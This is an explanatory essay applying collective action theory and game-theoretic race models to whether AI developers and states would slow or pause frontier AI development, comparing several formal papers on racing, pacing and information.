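# Coordination Mechanisms for Collective Action Problems in Steering Advanced AI

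## What is a collective action problem, and is steering AI one?

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing its AI work alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma is one type of collective action problem, a situation in which each member of a group acts in its own interest and the result is one they all like less than another they could reach together. Overfishing and traffic congestion are other examples.

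Steering advanced AI means influencing how fast people develop it, how carefully, and for what purposes. The groups that would have to act together are millions of citizens, the handful of frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time), and governments with no authority above them. The same theory applies to all three groups, but it does not predict the same result for each.

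### Public goods and free riding

Most of the theory starts from the public good, something whose benefit reaches everyone whether or not they paid for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) defines the term more exactly, calling a good public for a given group if nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest of the group once one member has it. The same good can therefore be public for one group and private for another. Olson's example is a parade, which is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands. One group's public good can also be another group's loss. A tariff, for example, raises prices for a whole industry, and the customers pay them. An agreement among AI companies to slow down raises the same concern, since selling fewer products at higher prices might benefit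 the companies whether or not it made anybody safer.

An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A company that tests a model thoroughly before release reduces some of the risk to strangers, who pay nothing for the testing. Benefits that spill over like this make free riding possible. A free rider enjoys a shared benefit but leaves others to provide it, and may want it as much as they do.

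### Why large groups do worse

Olson argued that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even when its members are all rational and agree on the goal and the means. Social scientists before him had commonly assumed that groups act on their interests much as individuals do. Olson's model was the competitive market, where every firm would like a higher price but is too small to affect it. Each firm therefore expands its output as long as an extra unit brings in more than it costs, so the price falls and the whole industry earns less. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would earn even less, because the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell.

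The size of a group affects whether any member will pay for a shared benefit. Suppose a measure costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group whose members share the benefit equally. In a group of four, each member gets 25, so any one of them would pay for the measure alone. In a group of ten, each gets 10, so none would. Olson added that in a larger group, even a small coalition is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost, and that finding, persuading and organising everyone is more expensive. He concluded that the larger the group, the further it falls short of the optimal amount of the good.

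Olson argued that a member of a large group has no reason to fear that if he stops contributing, others will stop too, because nobody will notice. In a union of a million workers, the loss of one person's dues has no noticeable effect, so no other member changes course because of it. His types of group therefore differ in whether members notice one another's contributions. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no one does, but members notice what the others do and can bargain. In a "latent" group, no single contribution makes a visible difference.

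In Olson's terms, citizens who worry about AI are a latent group. Frontier developers look more like an intermediate group, since each follows the others' releases closely, and Olson thought such groups may or may not provide themselves with the good. His later dictionary article, *collective action* (2008), is more hopeful about small groups, which he expected normally to succeed through voluntary cooperation if they have time to bargain. AI developers may not have that time, because the field moves so fast. Olson also expected the burden to fall unevenly, which he called the exploitation of the great by the small. The member with the most at stake provides as much of the good as suits it, and the smaller members, who receive the same amount anyway, contribute little or nothing.

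Large groups do sometimes act, which Olson explained by selective incentives, rewards or punishments that members receive individually according to whether they contributed. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Medical associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. States collect taxes, and Olson observed that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite its citizens' patriotism. A selective incentive works only if it is worth more to the member than the member's share of the cost. A licence or government contract open only to careful developers would be a selective incentive in this sense, if it were valuable enough.

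The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a related argument about resources that people use up. As the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* explains, a herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain, while everyone who grazes there bears the damage. Herders who each make the sensible choice can therefore ruin the land. Hardin's remedy, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", though the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that some communities manage a commons by rules of their own. Hardin's herders have the same incentive as Olson's members, who fail to supply something good, because whoever overuses a resource or withholds a contribution keeps the benefit while everyone shares the consequences.

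### Ten developers, two games

Game theory gives a more exact description of the obstacle. In a simple example, each of ten AI developers can take care, which might mean months of extra testing, but doing so lowers its own payoff by 3.

In the spillover game, a developer that takes care gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten developers, including itself, for a total of 10. If all ten take care, each receives 10 and ends with 7, compared with 0 if none does. But whatever the others do, a developer that takes care gets back only 1 of the 3 it gives up, so it ends up 2 worse off than if it had not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does best by defecting, which here means not taking care, even though all would be better off if nobody defected.

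In the all-or-nothing game, care still costs each developer 3, but each gains 5 if all ten take care and nothing otherwise. A developer that expects the other nine to take care does best to join them, since it ends with 2 instead of 0, while one that expects any of them not to does best to save its money. The game therefore has two equilibria, all ten taking care and none doing so, in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Economists call this an assurance game.

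| Other developers taking care | Spillover game: take care | Spillover game: do not | All-or-nothing game: take care | All-or-nothing game: do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 of 9 | 3 | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 of 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The two games need different remedies. Trust doesn't help in the spillover game, because a developer certain that the other nine will take care still ends with 9 by defecting and only 7 by taking care. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of more than 2 for carelessness or a reward of more than 2 for care would be enough. Repeated dealings can sometimes have the same effect as a fine, if the parties are patient, can see what the others do and expect no last round. The all-or-nothing game needs no fines or rewards, because the developers already want to take care if the others will. They need only good reason to believe that the others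 will.

Cooperation among ten developers requires a lot of trust. Taking care is worthwhile on average only if the chance that all nine others do the same exceeds 60 per cent. Suppose a developer thinks each rival is 90 per cent reliable and that their choices are independent. The chance that all nine take care is then about 39 per cent, which is too low. Each rival would have to be more than 94 per cent reliable. Two players need much less trust. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a textbook game in which two people each receive 2 if both pay 1, so each need only think the other more likely than not to pay. The textbook calls it "sensible" to expect that both will. That expectation does not extend to ten companies unless they have some way to check on one another.

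Olson raised a further difficulty with arrangements that require every member to take part. Any one member can block the arrangement, so each has a reason to hold out for a bribe. A developer that would prefer to be careful might still refuse to sign an agreement until the others paid it.

Suppose instead that everyone gains 5 as soon as one developer pays the 3. Each developer would rather that another paid, but would pay if it were sure that nobody else would, so they may all wait too long. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

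The employees' statement does not settle which game AI developers are playing. Fortune (2026) reported that the employees asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A developer in either game could sincerely want such tools, because in both games developers do better if all of them hold back than if none do. The games differ in whether one developer would then gain by racing while the others hold back. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, that AI governance meets five conditions that together make a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Four of them are fairly easy to accept: many independent actors, choices that harm others, a better result if all cooperate, and difficult enforcement. The fifth, that defecting is the better choice for each actor whatever the others do, is in dispute. It holds if a developer that races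 alone wins the market and adds little to its own danger, but it fails if that developer's haste is likely to cause a disaster that destroys it too.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The ten-developer games also differ in how separate efforts combine into a shared result. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) pointed out that the amount of a public good, which economists had long assumed to be the sum of all contributions, may instead equal the smallest or the largest one. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, in which the Berkeley economist Hal Varian applied the idea to computer security, illustrates the three cases with a city's walls. Let x₁ to xₙ be the builders' individual efforts. If the city depends on a single wall whose strength is the sum of their work, the shared result is x₁ + … + xₙ. If the wall is uneven and only as good as its lowest point, the result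 is the minimum of the xs. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is the maximum.

The benefit of published safety research depends roughly on the sum of everyone's contributions. Every developer can read a paper on how to test a model or detect deception, including developers that published nothing, so free riding is easy. In Varian's model, the party with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and everyone else free rides.

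Avoiding a catastrophe that any developer could cause is a weakest-link good. If one careless company out of ten can lose control of a dangerous system, extra caution at the other nine does little to protect anyone. Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods are less underprovided than goods that depend on the sum of everyone's contributions. No member can free ride on the others, because a member that cuts back lowers the level of the good for itself as well. The all-or-nothing game has the same structure.

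Varian shows that when all parties have the same costs and benefits, the best equilibrium in the weakest-link case is also the best result for the group, however many parties there are. When their costs differ, the party with the highest cost of taking care sets the level for everyone. Adding parties therefore makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer might be more reluctant than anyone already there. But a newcomer might also be able to provide care at a lower cost than the others, which makes a system that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts more reliable. More AI developers could thus mean more safety research but less protection against disaster.

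Inventing a fix is a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a dependable way to keep advanced systems under human control and publishes it, failed attempts elsewhere waste only the resources spent on them. Hirshleifer expected underprovision to be worst for this kind of good, since each party has reason to wait for another to succeed. Experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supported the ordering, with the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. But a fix protects people only if developers use it. If it is expensive or slows a product down, adoption is again a weakest-link problem, and may be harder to achieve than the invention.

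Few real cases fit one formula exactly. Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* described intermediate cases in which every contribution counts but the smallest ones matter most. This probably describes AI accidents better than a strict minimum does, because careless developers differ in how much damage they could do, and a second careless developer adds to the danger from the first.

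Brooks has a more basic objection. Hirshleifer's own illustration was a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their stretch of coast, so that the sea comes in over the lowest one. Brooks noticed that an islander could instead build a dyke all the way round his own land. He would then stay dry whatever his neighbour did, so the good is no longer a strict weakest link. But he has to build more. If two owners split a square island down the middle, a dyke all the way round one half is as long as three sides of the island. The other owner can rely on the stretch that crosses the middle and build only along his own coast, which is as long as two sides. Together they build five sides' worth of dyke, when four would have protected them both. Whether this matters for AI depends on the hazard. A hospital can harden its computers against attacks by another company's model. It is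 hard to think of any private protection against a system that escapes human control altogether, so the weakest-link description still fits that hazard.

### When one mistake is enough

The developers discussed so far were careless to save money or time, but a group can also end up with a bad outcome when all its members share the same aims and none is trying to gain at the others' expense. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford, named this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each must judge, with some error, whether the step is wise. Only one member has to think so for the step to happen, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

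Suppose ten developers each consider releasing a system that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 per cent. Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure, but the risk still grows with the number of parties able to act. Fines for bad faith and greater confidence in the others' good intentions do not remove this risk, but a habit or rule of deferring to the group's judgement before taking an irreversible step helps.

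### Where interests meet and where they part

De Neufville and Baum (2021) bring these distinctions together in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, a review of the AI literature. They use "collective action" broadly, for any case in which the actions of two or more agents combine to achieve a result, and separate situations in which individual and collective interests converge from those in which they diverge. Interests converge when developers agree on a common technical platform. Developers may prefer different platforms, but once most have settled on one, the rest gain by joining. De Neufville and Baum class the prisoner's dilemma as a case of divergence, along with adversarial competition to build AI first. The assurance game doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the developers' interests converge on "all", but a developer that doubts the others has good reason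 to choose "none".

The review also considers whether a result depends on one actor or many, and whether a provider can withhold a good from people who do not pay for it. By the second test, part of AI safety is not a collective action problem. A company that makes its model more reliable can charge customers for the reliability, and to that extent it has a commercial reason to take care. The collective action problem arises when customers will not pay for further care because most of the benefit goes to other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) says only that responsible development "may" require companies to solve collective action problems between them.

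Not every race is harmful, either. According to de Neufville's summary of the review (2021), competition could bring useful forms of AI sooner, and it becomes dangerous when the desire to win conflicts with the general interest in safety. The people involved may disagree about whether there is such a conflict. If a company's leaders think their current precautions are sufficient, they don't see the race as a bad result that everyone would like to escape. By the definition at the start, the competing companies then have a disagreement about the risk rather than a collective action problem, and a promise that rivals will slow down gives that company no reason to do the same.

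## When do rivals race, and when do they hold back?

Whether a developer gains by racing while its rivals hold back depends on how much a lead is worth, how dangerous it is to rush, and whether the others would notice and respond. Neither the employees' statement nor executives' public remarks settle this. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. But the remarks are also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm would race whatever its rivals did. Formal models of the race give different answers, and they appear to conflict on whether it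 is safer for rivals to know more about each other.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

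A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose complete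 safety. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones, which have more room to be careful. The chance of disaster is 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] when µ is above it.

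If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. When the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth at most about s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. A leader that is only just ahead therefore takes almost no precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] if µ is greater than e.

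With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a larger µ, because teams then differ so much in capability that cutting corners gains them little. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, but at µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, when teams know only their own capability, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

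The surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams are safest when none of them knows anything, and when enmity is at its maximum they are less safe knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. (With low enmity and a small µ that last comparison can reverse.)

This model explains why a race might turn careless, but not how teams could get out of one. Each team chooses once, and then somebody wins. No team can watch what another does and respond to it, so promises and threats are useless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but their model doesn't include such an agreement.

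### A pause between two states

In that model, a team's loss from a disaster can never exceed the value of a win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this limit and reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. These are reasons to look carefully at the paper's assumptions, though they don't make its mathematics wrong.

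Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that pauses creates no risk of catastrophe, but if a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The choice depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing without a catastrophe is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The uncertainty, σ, is how much luck, rather than capability, decides who wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 88 per cent when Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1.

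Let s = 0.85 be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let P be a state's chance of winning if both choose alike. A state whose rival pauses will pause too if C is at least

[W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × (1 − P) − 1.

A state whose rival races will still pause if C is at least

[sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × (1 − P) − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these cutoffs are about 1.6 and 8.9. They separate three of what Roussel and his co-authors call strategic worlds. When C is below 1.6, the states are in Preemption, which is a prisoner's dilemma in this case, and both race. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust, an assurance game. When C is above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where a state would pause even if its rival raced.

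The fourth world, Subversion, occurs only when one rival is ahead. If the leader's head start is 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the leader has slowed down. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

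The cutoffs for equal states move a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Assumptions | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Lower risk (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Rivals have more reason to pause under uncertainty, because a sprint is less likely to decide the outcome, and when the winner's advantage is smaller, because they lose less by coming second.

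The 15 per cent is hard to defend as a measurement. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys in which median forecasts of human extinction were often around 5 per cent and in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes that bad. They then use 15 per cent as an estimate for catastrophes in general. The formulas also use this number for the speed a state gains by racing, though there is no particular reason for the danger of racing to equal its advantage. Lowering the number to 5 per cent therefore makes racing both less dangerous and less useful, which is why one cutoff in the last row of the table rises and the other falls.

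A bigger problem is that a pause in this model is a slower race with no accidents. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely, and neither loses anything from the delay. That might describe a temporary halt that gave researchers time to solve the safety problem, but not a prohibition lasting decades, which a state might find much less attractive.

So the preprint supports the modest claim that a state can have a selfish reason to pause if it fears catastrophe enough, and that this fear need not be extreme if the state trusts its rival to pause too. The preprint can't show how states would come to trust each other, because trust develops over time and in this model, too, they choose only once.

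### Developing at the speed of safety

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a preprint from later that month, examines when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

Two firms each choose, at every moment, a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past development, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the frontier passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called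 the hazard, which stays the same or rises as the frontier pulls further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means developing at speed g, so that the frontier stays exactly on the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at rate β for each unit its rival adds, with α greater than β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r. Because the hazard may change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard.

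When two firms start level on the threshold, their profits grow at α − β if both race and at the slower rate g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the hazard. Racing is worth more if the effective hazard is below this difference in growth.

If pacing forever is worth less to each firm than a joint race, no promise or threat can hold a firm back. A firm that races from a level start can't fall behind, because its rival can't go faster than top speed. The frontier is therefore where it would be if both had raced, and the danger is the same. The firm's profits are at least as high as in a joint race, and higher if the rival has slowed down. Each firm can thus guarantee itself the value of a joint race whatever the other does, so it won't accept less by pacing forever.

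Below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race to the alternative, so they don't have a collective action problem with each other. The race hurts everyone else, but those losses don't appear in the firms' profits, and it would take an outside party to change the result. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms cared about the wider losses from a disaster.

To find the upper cutoff, suppose the rival always races and a firm with a small lead considers slowing to speed g until the rival catches up. The rival's progress will hurt the firm's profits either way, so by slowing down the firm gives up only its own growth, (1 − g)α. In exchange, it keeps the frontier on the threshold for a while and avoids the hazard. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the firm does better by slowing down temporarily, even against a rival that never does. Racing at all times is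 then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

Between the two cutoffs, racing together and pacing together are both equilibria. The danger is great enough that firms prefer pacing together, but not great enough for either to slow down alone. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, the growth a firm regains when its rival slows down too.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of the other, with profits about 35 per cent higher. If both firms race at once, the leader's future profits are worth 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and both then race, it gets 0.3396, so a leader that expects this will not slow down.

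The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, though. If the rival responds by pacing once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.370, about 7 per cent more than from racing. A leader that thought this response more than about 17 per cent likely would do better, on average, by slowing down first. The ten developers in the all-or-nothing game needed far more trust than that. Slowing down first would be riskier for a leader with a larger lead.

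Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth. A higher hazard also helps, as does patience when the hazard rises over time, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work moves almost as quickly as the firms can.

Timing also matters, because a pause that firms would have accepted early on may not be in their interest later. A system already beyond the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms far ahead of safety would have to give up a lot of growth and still live with the hazard while they waited. Past a certain distance, they do better to keep racing.

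### The threat of renewed racing

It may seem odd that two selfish firms would pace at all. Suppose that they start level, that the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and that each must commit itself forever to one speed. With the same values of α, β, r and g, a firm's payoffs would be as follows:

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pace forever | 0.400 | 0.256 |
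| Race forever | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome changes because firms don't commit themselves forever. A firm would get 0.417 by racing alone, but its rival will see it racing and start too. The firm can therefore expect only 0.345, which is less than the 0.400 it already has.

One strategy that uses this threat is the grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either stops, and then both race forever. The threat works only if a firm is willing to carry it out, which it is as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, since racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under this condition, permanent pacing from a level start is possible exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. With the profits in their main model, this requires an effective hazard of at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same lower cutoff as before.

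If each firm can see at once what the other does, the harshness of the grim trigger gains them nothing, because a milder strategy works over the same range. Under the milder strategy, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, the leader waits if the frontier is not too far ahead of safety, and then both pace again. This would also be safer if firms sometimes misread each other, since under the grim trigger one mistaken accusation would start a race that ends only in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh do not examine this danger, because firms in their model may receive information late but never receive false information.

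In 1986, Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known theorem about how repeated dealings can sustain cooperation. Dasdan objects that AI development lacks the patience, endless repetition and perfect observation that such results require. His working paper is weak evidence, but the objection is worth answering. Observation need not be perfect, as the case of hidden progress shows. Firms do need some patience, but less when the technology is more dangerous.

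The assumption of endless repetition is harder to defend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever wins. Profits depend smoothly on who is ahead, and a firm that falls behind can always catch up if the leader slows down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, the game ends when one developer finishes first. A developer that expected some future system to give it permanent dominance would have little to fear from a rival's decision to race afterwards, so the threat that sustains pacing would fail. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies could restrain themselves is about whether one of them could win permanently.

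Cooperation between firms doesn't guarantee safety, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is constant and firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. The rest of the world would presumably prefer that they pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may be further ahead than its products suggest. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L between a model's development and its release. During the delay, the model earns nothing, poses no danger and is invisible to the other firm.

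A firm that secretly starts racing has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which lasts because the rival can at best race at the same top speed. The firm then earns higher profits until a disaster ends them. A longer delay makes the lead larger and so strengthens the temptation to race.

In the middle range of hazards, there is a longest delay that pacing can survive. With a constant hazard and the same α, β, r and g, the formulas give these limits:

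| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Pacing is impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | No limit |

One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, so these numbers do not convert into months, but they can still be compared. Hidden progress matters most when the firms regard the technology as only moderately dangerous. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating would become worthwhile only if a firm could race in secret for more than 0.61 units, by which point its profits would be about two and a half times its rival's. At 0.6, even a short period of secrecy would ruin the arrangement.

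Above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing at any delay because the hazard alone deters them from racing, but they can also get stuck in a race. For the version with hidden models, Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium, under which both firms can race from a level start at any delay, however high the hazard. If one firm slowed down alone, its rival would still push the frontier past the threshold.

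Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they release anything. They suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the companies. How much evaluators can detect is a separate question, but a firm that wants to hold back has an incentive to let them in, because it gains if its rival can see that it is holding back.

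### Knowing how strong a rival is, and knowing what it does

According to Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safer when they know less about each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. Part of the explanation is in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two states again trade safety for speed, but how reliably the one with the higher score wins now depends on the decisiveness of the race, m. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and as m grows, its chance of winning approaches the certainty that Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

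When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, so the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one can be careful. Or they may find that they are close, and cut safety to get ahead. The second effect is larger in a decisive race, because a tiny advantage settles the outcome. In a less decisive race, a small cut in safety achieves little, so even close rivals take care. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. As before, states are safest if they don't even know their own capabilities.

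Emery-Xu and his colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to build missiles rather than giving up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented a dangerous build-up. With satellites, information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was a close second, and it sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and his colleagues offer only one case for each combination of what the rivals know and how far apart they are, so the history illustrates the model more than it tests it.

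Luck explains why knowledge of capabilities is only sometimes harmful, but it doesn't fully explain the conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, which arises because the models are about knowledge of different things. In both models that trade safety for speed, states or teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single decision, so they can't respond to how careful their rivals are. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, and the prospect of a response leads them all to hold back. Emery-Xu and his co-authors note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can make their conduct depend on each other's. Armstrong and his co-authors warn in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

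An evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed speed will usually also learn how advanced its systems are. If that information reaches the other companies and the agreement then collapses, they may end up in the situation that Armstrong and his co-authors feared, a close race in which everybody knows how close it is. This is a reason for inspectors to tell rivals whether a company has kept its word but not how capable its models are, if they can find a way to separate the two.

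Knowing what a rival is doing can backfire too. In the earlier model from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, so it can't threaten to resume racing. If its rival would notice the stop immediately, both firms stop by the time one of them would choose to stop if it expected its rival's technology to advance no further. If the rival would take too long to notice, both may race until disaster.

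Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops under any circumstances. When the firms think this very likely, they always race to ruin. When they trust each other a great deal, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either racing to ruin or stopping at once can be an equilibrium, and slightly faster detection can do harm. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally may now prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, since the proof will arrive soon, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Going first becomes safe only when detection is faster still, because the rival will then follow almost at once.

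### Many players, domestic politics and mistakes

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, and Roussel and his co-authors model only two states. More players would not necessarily prevent restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh say that their result for firms that see each other perfectly can extend to any number of firms. The last firm still racing would want to stop, the firm before it knows this, and so on back to the first. But each step of this reasoning depends on firms being rational and on all the others knowing it, and ten firms require more steps than two.

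In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study many firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances.

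None of the three main models includes domestic politics. They treat states and companies as single actors that know what they want, which Roussel and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A US administration faces a presidential election every four years, and wanting to stay in office may lead it to choose policies that harm the country in the long run. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such a government would discount the future heavily, which makes pacing harder if the hazard grows over time. A change of government could also end a policy of restraint that both sides had expected to continue, and a threat or promise is less credible if the person who made it may soon be out of office.

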